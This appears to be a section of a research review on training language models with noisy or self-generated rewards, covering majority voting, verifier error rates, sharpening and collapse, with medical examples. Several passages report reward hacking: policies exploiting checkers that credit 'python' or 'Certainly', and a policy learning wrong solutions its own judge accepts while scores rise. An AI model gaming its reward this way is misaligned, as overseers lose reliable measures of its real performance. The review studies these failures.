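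| Constitutional-AI-style | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.41 |

Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of rewards for a question's rollouts point in the same direction. It is 1 when the lists match up to a scaling factor and 0 when they are unrelated. The other two columns show the average absolute error and the average squared error. These would be identical if every reward were 0 or 1, because squaring an error of 0 or 1 doesn't change it. Fang and colleagues must have put the rewards on another scale first, so the error columns are safer to read as a ranking than as error rates.

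The row names can be misleading. The "entropy-based" reward is EMPO's, which measures agreement, so the comparison includes no certainty reward. In the model-based row, the policy, a 3-billion-parameter model, graded its own solutions on a five-point scale. A model that small is a poor judge of competition mathematics, and the same kind of reward matched the answer key better with the larger Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The last row comes from a reward model that Fang and colleagues trained after the pattern of Constitutional AI. Bai and colleagues designed that procedure to judge harm, so it is not surprising that the reward model failed to recognise correct algebra.

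Majority voting also worked about as well as the answer key in training. After training on the full set of MATH training problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 49.8% on MATH-500 with majority voting and 49.7% with true answers.

### Why free-text advice doesn't fit

Voting requires answers that a program can extract and compare. Many general tasks have no suitable rule for this, as He and colleagues point out, and Fang and colleagues exclude writing tasks and mathematical proofs. Voting also takes a lot of sampling. Zuo and colleagues' settings for the AIME, 64 rollouts per question over 80 passes, total 5,120 per question. Fang and colleagues had to discard questions on which the winning answer got less than 20% or more than 80% of the votes, because without that filter the policy learned to end every solution with the answer 0.

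Suppose a parent asks what to do about a child's fever, and the policy writes eight replies covering fluids, medication, dose and warning signs. EMPO's strict test of meaning would probably put each reply in its own group, because each omits something that another includes. Every reply would then get a reward of 1/8, and the policy would learn nothing. A looser test might group all eight as "rest, fluids, see a doctor if it gets worse", and the reply with a dangerous dose would get the same reward as the others. With a test between these two, the rewards would depend on which differences a model treats as important.

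Fang and colleagues suggest rewriting knowledge questions as multiple choice. Somebody then has to write the options and make sure one is right, which brings back some of the expert's work. Having fewer possible answers also makes wrong answers more likely to match each other.

Certainty rewards can score any text, and some evidence suggests that they improve open-ended replies. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4.1 compares a model's replies with those of a reference model, Intuitor raised Qwen2.5-3B's win rate from 3.7% to 7.1%, slightly more than training with correct mathematics answers did. But a win rate measures how often the judge prefers a model's replies, and a judge can prefer a reply that contains a medical error.

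Self-certainty also averages over every token. In a 200-token reply about fever, a dose that takes up one token accounts for half a per cent of the score. A reply with the wrong dose could easily outscore one with the right dose if the rest of its wording is more familiar.

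## Where does reward noise come from, and how much can training tolerate?

Reward noise is any difference between the reward a rollout gets and the reward a correct judgement would have given it, as when a reply with a dangerous dose outscores a safe one. Expert answer keys, checking programs and model judges produce noise too. The errors include false positives, where a wrong answer earns a reward, and false negatives, where a right answer doesn't. The table lists the main sources of noise, with a medical example of each.

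| Source of noise | Medical example |
|---|---|
| Wrong or outdated label | The key still uses the 2016 conversion factor for methadone, so a rollout that uses the current factor gets 0. |
| Several defensible answers | A question asks which drug to try first for uncomplicated high blood pressure. Guidelines accept several types, but the key lists only one. |
| Checker misreads a right answer | The key has "0.5 mg" and the rollout has "500 micrograms", so a program that compares the text gives it 0. |
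| Judge swayed by style | A warm, well-organised reply about a child's fever gets top marks, although its paracetamol dose is ten times too high. |
| Right answer, wrong reasoning | For a patient with high potassium, a rollout correctly stops spironolactone, but on the grounds that the tablets contain potassium. (They make the kidneys retain it.) |
| Misconception shared by the samples | Nearly every rollout mistakes acute porphyria, a rare disease that causes severe abdominal pain, for appendicitis, and the majority vote rewards the mistake. |

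Whether rewarding the spironolactone rollout is an error depends on what the reward is for. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, treats such a reward as a false positive if the designer wants sound reasoning as well as a right answer. Requiring both seems the better standard for medicine, because a model that attributes high potassium to potassium in the tablets will overlook ACE inhibitors, which raise potassium without containing any.

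Rule-based checkers, which compare answers with a key, mostly err by rejecting right answers, while model judges more often accept wrong ones. In one MATH-500 comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a model judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. In medicine, a weak model judge that graded answers against rubrics had 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives. Those figures come from comparing the judge with a panel of stronger models, so they don't include any mistakes the judge and panel shared.

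### Why a noisy reward can still teach

Let a be the rate at which a checker rewards wrong answers, and b the rate at which it refuses right ones. A right answer earns a reward of 1 with probability 1 − b, so its expected reward is 1 − b. A wrong answer's expected reward is a. The gap between them is

(1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

A noisy checker rewards a wrong answer with probability a and rejects a right one with probability b. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.1, a right answer gets an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong one gets 0.2. The gap is 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect checker. GRPO compares rollouts with one another, so any positive gap pushes the policy in the right direction on average. If a and b are both 0.5, the reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, and the gap is 0. If they add up to more than 1, wrong answers get more reward on average than right ones.

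Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive this result for a single question in *Rate or Fate?* and work out its effect in GRPO. They call the gap J, after the statistic Youden's index, and show that right and wrong rollouts differ in average advantage by J / σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In the earlier example, with five right rollouts out of eight, a perfect key gives a difference of 1 / 0.484, or 2.07. In a large group with the same proportions, the noisy checker rewards 63.75% of rollouts, so σ is 0.481 and the difference is 0.7 / 0.481, or 1.46. The push towards right answers is therefore about 70% as strong as with a perfect key.

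If p is the probability that the policy answers the question wrongly, the simplest version of their model has p changing over time at the rate

dp/dt = −η · (J / σ) · p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate. When J is positive, p shrinks towards 0, and when J is negative, p grows towards 1. The size of J affects only the speed, so training with J at 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as with J at 1. The equation also gives no change when p is exactly 1, because training then has no right answers to reinforce.

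Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipped the test results at fixed rates. The table shows the percentage of new problems the model solved on its first attempt, averaged over five runs.

| Wrong answers rewarded (a) | Right answers refused (b) | Gap | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 12.8% |
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
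| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The checker with a gap of 0.7 produced 5.8 points, compared with 8.0 for the perfect checker. The two rows with a gap of 0.3 suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives.

Training stopped after two passes through the problems, so nobody knows whether the noisy runs would have caught up. Rad and colleagues also switched off the penalty for drifting from the reference copy of the model. Their equations predict that with the penalty on, as it usually is in GRPO, noise lowers final accuracy as well as the speed of learning, because a weaker reward can't move the model as far from where it started.

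### How a good average can hide bad questions

The rates a and b can vary between questions. Suppose a model judge grades 1,000 diagnostic questions, 950 about common diseases and 50 about rare ones. On the common diseases, a is 0.15 and b is 0.05, so the gap, 1 − a − b, is 0.8. On the rare ones, the judge tends to mark the similar-looking common disease as correct. It accepts 80% of wrong answers and rejects 70% of right ones, so the gap is 1 − 0.8 − 0.7, or −0.5.

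The average gap over all 1,000 questions is 0.95 × 0.8 − 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.735, which looks good, but training on the 50 rare-disease questions pushes the policy towards the wrong diagnosis. This could easily go unnoticed in an overall test score. If accuracy rose from 70% to 80% on common diseases and fell from 30% to 10% on rare ones, overall accuracy would still rise from 68% to 76.5%.

The closest published evidence comes from programming. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied test suites that let some faulty programs pass. On average the leaks looked harmless, and accuracy on new problems stayed within a margin set in advance. Yet close to half of the unearned reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on tasks that an inspection before training could identify. This shows that errors cluster, but it does not establish a negative gap on particular tasks.

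A wrong label in the answer key can make the gap negative. Every right rollout for that question gets 0, so b is 1 and the gap is −a, where a is the share of wrong rollouts that match the label. If the policy never gives the labelled answer, a is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the question. If the label is the policy's most common mistake, a might be 0.8 and the gap −0.8. A majority vote that picks the wrong answer is much closer to the second case, because its pseudo-label is by definition the policy's most common answer.

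*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes correcting rewards for the verifier's known error rates. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability a and rejects a right one with probability b, subtracting a from the reward and dividing by 1 − a − b makes the expected reward 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With a at 0.2 and b at 0.1, a reward of 1 becomes 1.14 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.29. Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO's normalisation would cancel this correction, so it has to be applied afterwards.

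The correction needs accurate rates, and a single pair of rates won't fix the rare-disease questions above. A hospital would need expert labels on rare cases to estimate separate rates for them, and those are the labels it was trying to avoid buying.

### Two opposed headlines

Two papers with opposite titles appeared within about a month of each other in spring 2026. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems. Each time a problem came up, they inverted the test results for its whole group of rollouts with a fixed probability. They drew again at random on every pass, so a problem with inverted rewards on one pass would probably have correct ones on the next.

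Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used labels that stayed wrong. They started from an existing set of mathematics problems whose labels were supposedly all incorrect answers written by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They checked 20 by hand and found that 8 were correct. They used GPT-5 Pro, a checking program and a GPT-5 judge to remove 16.4% of the set, then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems. To test human errors, they corrected 372 of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries, and trained models on the original and corrected versions.

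A third study, *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* by Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), replaced some of the correct labels with the policy's most frequent wrong answer. It tested Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and problems about graphs (networks of connected points).

| Study | Policy and task | Kind of error | Share wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, Python | Random, redrawn on each pass | Up to 20% | Within 1 point of clean training |
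| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, Python | Random, redrawn on each pass | 30% | 2 points below clean training |
| Zhu and Kang | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | The model's own wrong answers | 10% | 1.5 points below clean training |
| Zhu and Kang | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | The model's own wrong answers | 100% | 9.8 points below clean training |
| Zhu and Kang | Five larger models, database queries | Human errors | 62% | 5.7 to 12.1 points below corrected labels |
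| Rahman and colleagues | Qwen, mathematics and science | The model's most frequent wrong answer | Up to 70% | Still improves |
| Rahman and colleagues | Llama, mathematics and science; Qwen, graphs | The model's most frequent wrong answer | 50% or more | Results deteriorate |

The papers' results conflict less than their titles do. Zhu and Kang call noise destructive because it lowers accuracy compared with clean labels. But even their model trained entirely on wrong labels did better than the untrained model when each had one attempt per question, although it did worse when each had several. The single-attempt gain matched that from a format reward, which is given for putting the final answer in a box, whether or not it is correct. So the wrong labels taught the model something about how to present answers, but probably didn't teach it any mathematics.

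Plesner and colleagues' finding is also narrower than their title suggests. They tested on 90 problems, and at 20% noise the 95% confidence interval for the change in performance ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 40% noise, performance dropped substantially.

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and code. Rahman and colleagues' science questions, which cover physics, chemistry and biology, are the nearest to medicine. On GPQA, Plesner and colleagues raised the score from 54.0% to 60.0% with clean training and to 60.3% with 30% noise, but they ran each setting only once. The one medical comparison is Ye and colleagues' experiment, in which the faulty MedCalc-Bench answer key did little harm beyond that benchmark.

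### Which errors do the damage

Random errors tend to cancel out. Inverting a group's rewards reverses the sign of every advantage, so if 20% of groups are inverted, 80% push the policy in the right direction and 20% push it in the opposite direction. The average push is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, or 60% of the push from clean rewards, which matches 1 − a − b when a and b are both 0.2.

How the errors are distributed within a group also matters. At a noise rate of 10%, Plesner and colleagues' final score was 0.883 when they inverted whole groups, 0.863 when they inverted single rollouts and 0.852 when they inverted single test results, compared with 0.884 without noise. One likely reason is that when all eight rollouts are correct, inverting the whole group leaves their rewards equal, so the policy learns nothing from them. If only one is wrongly marked incorrect, the policy learns to favor the other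 seven over it even though all eight are correct.

A systematic error repeats on every training pass. Zhu and Kang's model received an average reward 149% higher on the wrong labels than on the clean ones, because the wrong labels were answers it already tended to give. Training then made it more confident in those answers. When half the labels were wrong, five modified training algorithms failed to recover the lost performance, including Cai and colleagues' correction, which was given the true error rates.

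The gap still helps explain why the damage is gradual. Suppose half of the policy's wrong rollouts on a mislabelled question match the wrong label. The gap is −0.5 on those questions and 1 on the rest, so the average stays positive until two thirds of the labels are wrong. This estimate is rough because it assumes that what the policy learns on one question carries over to others. Rahman and colleagues also made learning easier by keeping only questions that the model got right between 1 and 15 times out of 16, so it could learn from every correctly labelled question.

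The worst systematic errors are those a policy can learn to trigger. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the policy reached 85.6% accuracy with a correct checker. Accuracy ended at 0.6% when the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "python", and levelled off at 64.3% when it instead accepted any answer opening with "Certainly". A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this harm, because the policy never learned to use it. A medical judge that gives credit to any reply containing "see your doctor" would encourage the same behaviour.

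For this reason, error rates measured before training can be falsely reassuring. The weak medical judge with 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives has a gap of 0.83 between its true and false positive rates. But Gupta and Joshi report that during training against a weak medical judge, the share of newly credited rubric items that didn't deserve credit grew from 39% to 65%. Plesner and colleagues found a similar problem in Python tasks when they replaced the tests with a model judge. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy finished at 0.869. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and fell to 0.652 while the judge's scores kept rising.

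Whether errors are random or systematic can't explain everything, though, because Rahman and colleagues used the same type of systematic error on every model and got different results. Prior training seems to account for much of the difference. The Qwen models had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics before reinforcement learning began. Llama's training rewards on mathematics rose almost identically whatever share of the labels was wrong, which suggests that it was memorising answers. Its reasoning also didn't support many of its correct answers.

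Rahman and colleagues tested this explanation by training a small Llama model on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then fine-tuning it on worked solutions. This model improved during reinforcement learning with 70% of the labels wrong, while the standard instruction-tuned Llama didn't. Fine-tuning on worked solutions without the extra text wasn't enough.

Some models also tolerate more random noise than others. Gupta and Joshi review an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped. A general-purpose model that has seen little medical text may therefore tolerate much less noise in medicine than the Qwen results in mathematics suggest. Nobody appears to have tested this by corrupting medical labels at controlled rates.

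### Why random rewards raised some scores

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, regardless of its answers. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for training with true answers, as Gupta and Joshi recount. The derivation above predicts no improvement, because a random reward has a gap of 0. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME.

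Shao and colleagues argue that GRPO's clipping strengthens habits the model already has. Under a common setting, clipping stops training from raising a token's probability further once it exceeds 1.2 times its old value, and from lowering it further once it falls below 0.8 times. A token that starts with a probability of 0.9 can rise to at most 1, which is 1.11 times its old value, so only the lower limit can affect it. Random pushes up and down then no longer cancel, and likely tokens become likelier. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to reason in a style that resembles code, which presumably helps it with mathematics, so strengthening that habit could raise its score.

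Another group found signs that the test problems were in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. On a benchmark that couldn't have been in the training data, only correct rewards gave stable gains. A third group calculated that the effect of clipping is too small to provide a learning signal. It also found that random rewards improved models outside the Qwen family, and linked these gains to how strong the model was before training. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open, since the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

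*Spurious Rewards* also reported large gains from training on wrong labels, but Zhu and Kang found that many of the labels in that dataset were correct. Once they removed those, the rest worked no better than a format reward. When they used random numbers as labels, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. Occasional strong pushes towards wrong answers may explain the damage. The policy rarely gives an answer that matches a random label, but if one rollout in their groups of 16 does so by accident, GRPO gives it an advantage of +3.87, the largest possible in a group that size.

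These findings cast doubt on some of the evidence for self-generated rewards. Zuo and colleagues' large gain on MATH-500 with majority voting also came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and Gupta and Joshi warn that contamination threatens every such result. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. MedQA is also older than the models that researchers now train on it. Before crediting a gain on MedQA to a self-generated reward, researchers should check how much the same model gains from a random reward or a format reward.

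## Why do gains from self-agreement often turn into losses?

An answer key contains the same mistakes throughout training, but a majority vote among the model's own answers changes as the model does. An update that makes an answer more common also makes it more likely to win the next vote. He et al. call this sharpening, because the model concentrates its probability on answers it already favoured. In their experiments, sharpening raised accuracy at first but later caused it to collapse.

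### How sharpening works

The usual training objective is to earn as much reward as possible, minus a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model. For majority voting, He and colleagues work out the best policy under that objective. It multiplies the probability of every rollout that reaches the winning answer by e^(1/β), then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the winning answer starts with probability p, its new probability is

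p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

If p is 0.4 and β is 0.5, then e^(1/β) is 7.39 and p′ is 2.96 / 3.56, or about 0.83. A second round that starts from the new model raises this to about 0.97.

The formula raises the probability of the model's most common answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. Suppose 40% of a model's rollouts diagnose appendicitis, 35% diagnose acute porphyria, and the rest are scattered. After two rounds of training, the model diagnoses appendicitis nearly every time, which is a large improvement if the patient has appendicitis. If the patient has porphyria, the probability of a correct diagnosis falls from 35% to 10% after the first round and to 1.6% after the second.

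Sharpening also doesn't change the mix of reasoning among rollouts with the same answer. If half of the rollouts with the answer "appendicitis" are soundly reasoned and half are guesses, half will still be guesses after sharpening.

He and colleagues prove a theorem about repeating this process on one question. They assume that the same answer wins every vote and that each update covers at least some minimum fraction of the distance to the optimum. Under those conditions, p converges to 1 and every other answer disappears. Eventually, 1 − p shrinks by a roughly constant factor with each update. The theorem gives this factor as e^(−1/β), or 0.135 in the example, but the proof supports that figure only if every update reaches the optimum. Real updates are smaller, so convergence takes longer.

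The result also depends on measuring the penalty from the latest model. A penalty always measured from the original model would hold p at 0.83 in the example. Even then, a weak penalty would offer little protection, because at β = 0.05 the first optimum is already almost exactly 1.

To check the theorem, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on four MATH-500 problems, with 1,024 rollouts per vote. The model's most common answer to each problem began with 7% to 15% of the votes and had 98.5% to 99.8% after 50 steps. The winning answer never changed during training. Most training uses far fewer rollouts, which makes a change of winner more likely.

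### From early gains to collapse

The theorem covers one question at a time, but a model trains on thousands, and what it learns from one affects its answers to the others. He et al. trained the same model on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with majority voting and once with correct answers. Early on, the majority-vote version matched or beat the version trained with correct answers on three competition benchmarks. Its reward then kept rising while its accuracy fell, a pattern known as collapse.

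In tests of five self-generated rewards, performance eventually declined at nearly every setting of sampling temperature, batch size, penalty and number of rollouts, though the rewards failed in different ways. A run that combined the most stable settings still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

| Reward | What happened | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
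| Majority vote | Slow decline | It scores only the final answer, so tricks of wording can't raise it |
| Self-certainty | Slow decline | It pushes less directly towards the likeliest tokens |
| Sequence probability | Very short answers | Every extra token lowers the product |
| Token entropy | Repetitive text | Predictable repetition improves the average |
| Average log-probability | Repetitive text | Predictable repetition improves the average |

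The slow decline of self-certainty occurred during a single pass through the data. When Rahman and colleagues trained for longer on a smaller set of 1,024 problems, self-certainty collapsed in every combination of model and subject they tried. Majority voting produced lasting improvement only in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialised in mathematics, which improved on both mathematics and science. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-3B improved on science for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output.

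He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 MATH-500 problems one at a time, with average log-probability as the reward. They tracked the answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely next token. That answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already favored, whether or not it was right.

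Training on wrong answers could still help the model solve other problems. On each of six problems, the rollout with the highest reward was usually wrong, yet training on any one of these problems led the model to solve two others that it had been getting wrong. Those two were favourable cases, because training on them directly had also fixed them. The model evidently tended towards the right answers already, and strengthening that tendency was enough.

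### Are small datasets safe?

In experiments by He and colleagues, every run lasted 600 steps and only the number of training problems varied. Runs on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs on 512 or more ended in reward hacking. Repeats with three random seeds gave the same result for 32 and 512 problems.

He and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise a few dozen answers through small, local changes, while hundreds of problems require changes that affect everything it does. After 600 steps, the model trained on 512 problems had drifted about twice as far from its starting point as the one trained on 32. They therefore consider test-time reinforcement learning a safe use of these rewards, since test sets are often small. Training on the 40 problems of one AMC competition raised accuracy there and on the AIME without causing a collapse.

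A more extreme test used 32 problems on which the majority was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority votes matched the correct answer, but scores on the AIME and AMC still rose. The training was "safe" in its effect on other problems, but on the 32 training problems the model was converging on wrong answers. If a hospital trained a model on 32 of its own difficult cases, those might be the cases it needed the model to get right.

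Small datasets don't prevent collapse in every model, either. Wang and colleagues trained five models on the 2025 AIME, which has 30 problems, and two of them collapsed under majority voting. In one of the two, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, nearly all the pseudo-labels were wrong from the start. Agreement among its rollouts rose towards 100% while its accuracy fell to zero.

### Why weaker models fail sooner

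*You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* (Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5 models of four sizes under the same training conditions. The table gives the models' MATH-500 scores in per cent. The last column shows the paper's own method, which uses majority voting but starts with easy problems and ignores any question on which no two rollouts agree.

| Parameters | Before training | True answers | Self-certainty | Majority vote | Easy problems first |
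|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.4 | 33.8 | 20.8 | 0.0 | 32.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 3.8 | 57.4 | 47.0 | 53.6 | 54.2 |
| 3 billion | 54.2 | 64.4 | 59.6 | 63.8 | 64.4 |
| 7 billion | 58.2 | 73.8 | 72.2 | 73.6 | 74.0 |

Training on majority-vote answers worked almost as well as training on true answers for the largest model, but it ruined the smallest. Early in training, the smallest model's rollouts often included no correct answer, so majority voting could not select one. The 1.5-billion-parameter model started with a lower score than a model a third its size, so much of its improvement probably came from learning to present its answers properly.

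Testing on one benchmark can also miss losses on another. Rewarding self-certainty raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500 by 5.4 points, but its score on GSM8K, which has easier school problems, fell from 73.3% to 26.6%.

Model size doesn't fully explain these failures. In He and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B failed within 40 training steps when rewarded by majority vote. A smaller Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters and fine-tuned by DeepSeek on reasoning from R1, still gave the right reward more than 80% of the time at the end of training.

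He and colleagues use this difference to choose a model. They train each candidate with majority voting and record the step at which fewer than 1% of its rewards are correct, which they call the Model Collapse Step. Across seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, those that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training with correct answers. The seven models lasted between 14 and 195 steps under settings chosen to speed up collapse. Testing all seven used 5.6 times fewer tokens than training them with correct answers.

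The measure also predicted those gains better than pass@k, which measures how often at least one of k attempts is right. On multiple-choice questions, pass@k approaches 100% with enough guesses, so it is a poor indicator of what a model knows.

Finding the Model Collapse Step requires correct answers to at least a sample of the questions, although He and colleagues say it requires none. The training itself uses no correct answers, but they define the accuracy of a reward by comparing it with the reward from an answer key. Seven models is also a small sample for a tool meant to guide expensive decisions.

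### Does the reasoning support the answer?

Rahman and colleagues trace the difference between models to whether their reasoning supports their answers, a property they call faithfulness. They first trained models on eight mathematics problems with correct answers. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct learned these problems faster than Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B but improved less on new ones. Llama came within 1% of its highest reward in 55 steps and had by then gained 10.8 points on MATH-500, while Qwen took 302 steps and gained 29.7 points.

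Llama's rollouts were more varied than Qwen's, so it had not run out of different solutions to try. A language model also judged whether each rollout's reasoning justified its final answer. On mathematics, Llama's reasoning gave its correct answers much less support than Qwen's did, which again suggests that Llama was memorising.

Faithfulness alone didn't distinguish the models on science questions, where nearly all the reasoning seemed to support the answers. Variety among the faithful rollouts was the best predictor across all three subjects. This is plausible, but the measure is more complicated and the evidence comes from a handful of models.

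Rahman and colleagues tested whether better reasoning would prevent the failure by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 mathematics problems. One version learned from full reasoning traces and another from final solutions only. Only the first improved substantially under majority voting. It did better still with the extra pretraining on mathematical text that also helped Llama tolerate wrong labels. The standard instruction-tuned Llama did not improve.

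This is good evidence that preparation before reinforcement learning matters, but weaker evidence about faithfulness in particular, because the reasoning traces also contained far more mathematics than the bare solutions. The researchers tested the remedy on only one model family and one subject.

Preparing a model this way also requires labels. Rahman and colleagues kept only traces whose final answers were correct, so they needed the answers to tens of thousands of problems before the label-free training began. In medicine, this preparation could require much of the expert work that the self-generated reward was supposed to save.

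### How right answers disappear

Average accuracy can rise while a model gets worse on many individual questions. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked accuracy on each problem as three models trained with majority voting. Before training, the models reliably solved 44.5% of the problems on two mathematics benchmarks. During training, they lost accuracy on 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7% from scratch.

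The damage depended heavily on the model. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse on 53.8% of the problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 13.8% and Qwen3-4B on 0.8%. Llama's overall score still rose from 43.9% to 52.1%.

Sharpening can raise a model's average accuracy while making it worse on some questions. Suppose a model answers five questions correctly in 20% of its rollouts and another five in 70%. After sharpening, it always gets the second five right but never the first five. Its average accuracy has risen from 45% to 50%. If the first five were about rare diseases, the model would have lost its ability to answer them correctly even though its test score improved.

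Lin and colleagues call the period before this loss the "correct-answer extinction window". On problems where Llama ended up worse or always wrong, the correct answer received about 58% of the votes early in training and almost none by the final third. Some decline was bound to appear because they selected problems that ended badly, but the high starting figure shows that the model lost many correct answers it had initially favoured.

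They also found that the flip rate, the share of problems whose winning answer changes from one step to the next, can warn of a loss without an answer key. The rate rises while answers compete and falls when the model settles on one, and it fell before accuracy visibly dropped. But a low flip rate isn't necessarily bad, because the model may have settled on the right answer.

### When sharpening is worth having

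A vote among many of a model's rollouts is often more accurate than a single rollout. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 40% of its rollouts and no wrong answer in more than 10%. A user who asks once will probably get a wrong answer, while a vote among 64 rollouts will almost always find the right one. Sharpening makes a single rollout nearly as accurate as the vote, so the user no longer needs 64 rollouts for each question, which is useful even if the model has learned nothing new.

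Wang and colleagues provide evidence for this. They recorded which MATH-500 problems each model could solve by majority vote before training, then checked how many of those it solved afterwards. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solved about 90% of them, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct solved nearly all. Both also solved some problems that the original vote had missed, so the original vote isn't a strict upper limit.

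Lin and colleagues found much more damage with the same Llama model on the same benchmark. Part of the difference is probably due to which problems the two groups counted. Wang and colleagues started with problems that the vote already solved. Lin and colleagues also counted problems where the right answer was in the minority, and sharpening is most likely to ruin those.

The case for sharpening is therefore strongest when the right answer is already the most common one and users need a quick reply that takes little compute. If users can run many rollouts for each question, taking a majority vote among them gives much of the same benefit. Voting also leaves the minority answers in the model, so a physician could still see, for example, that a third of the rollouts had suggested porphyria.

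### Do the remedies prevent collapse or delay it?

Wang and colleagues' method, which makes smaller updates when votes are split, helps somewhat. It collapsed in 2 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, both on the 2025 AIME, compared with 3 for majority voting, 3 for voting across paraphrases and 11 for a reward based on low entropy.

Lin and colleagues' method, TTRL-Guard, reduces rewards while the winning answer keeps changing and gives a small reward to minority answers with at least a quarter of the votes. It also skips many updates on questions that were once contested and have since settled. For Llama, it cut the share of problems that got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%.

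Roy and colleagues' easy-first method prevented collapse on every model they tested. It kept the smallest model from collapsing on MATH-500, as the table shows, but that model's score on the science test GPQA still fell from 28.8% to 22.7%. The method also needs problems that the model can already solve fairly often.

The evidence for filtering is clearer over several rounds of training. Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied self-play in *Learning What to Practice*, where one model writes mathematics questions and another learns to answer them from majority votes. With a basic filter that dropped questions whose votes were too split or too unanimous, 83% of the majority-vote labels were correct after the first round and 65% after the fifth. Their system, DiagEvo, also uses a record of the answering model's recurring mistakes to guide new questions, which raised the fifth-round figure to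 72%. Requiring the winning answer to have at least 1.6 times as many votes as the runner-up raised it to 75%.

DiagEvo's measures postponed the decline but did not prevent it. Without the record of mistakes, Qwen3-8B's average mathematics score peaked at 69.5% in the third round and fell to 68.0% by the seventh. With the record, the score peaked at 72.3% in the fifth round and fell to 71.4% by the seventh.

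The slowly updated teacher in the second version of Co-rewarding should slow the feedback between the policy and its pseudo-labels. But the teacher still follows the policy, so a mistake that lasts long enough will reach it. The long runs by He and colleagues and by Rahman and colleagues didn't include such a teacher, so they don't show whether it prevents collapse. Setting the pseudo-labels once before training, as some medical studies do, breaks the feedback entirely, but the mistakes in the original vote remain. In a deliberately extreme test, He and colleagues made 1,024 updates with rewards from a single initial set of votes, and scores on all three competition benchmarks fell to zero.

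Early stopping is the simplest remedy, since the gains usually come before the losses. But it is hard to know when to stop, because the reward keeps rising even as performance collapses. For this reason, Wang and colleagues reported each model's score at the end of training rather than its best score. Wei and colleagues needed 600 labelled questions to choose the best checkpoint for DiagEvo. That is far fewer labels than training would require, but in medicine physicians would have to supply them, including enough rare cases to reveal a decline that the average hides.

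He and colleagues see more promise in rewards based on checking the work. They trained two Qwen models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Each model judged whether its own solutions were correct, and those verdicts served as the reward. The verdicts became less accurate around step 200, as the policy learned to produce wrong solutions that its own judge accepted, but their accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50%. The share of correct solutions rose throughout.

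The instruction-tuned version of the smaller model improved from above 60% accuracy to above 80%. The version without instruction training improved with only one of the two checking prompts tested. Even a weak model can check Countdown solutions, because it only has to check the arithmetic. There is no such quick check for a proposed diagnosis, and judging one may take as much medical knowledge as making it.

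## How close do self-generated labels come to expert labels on medical examinations?

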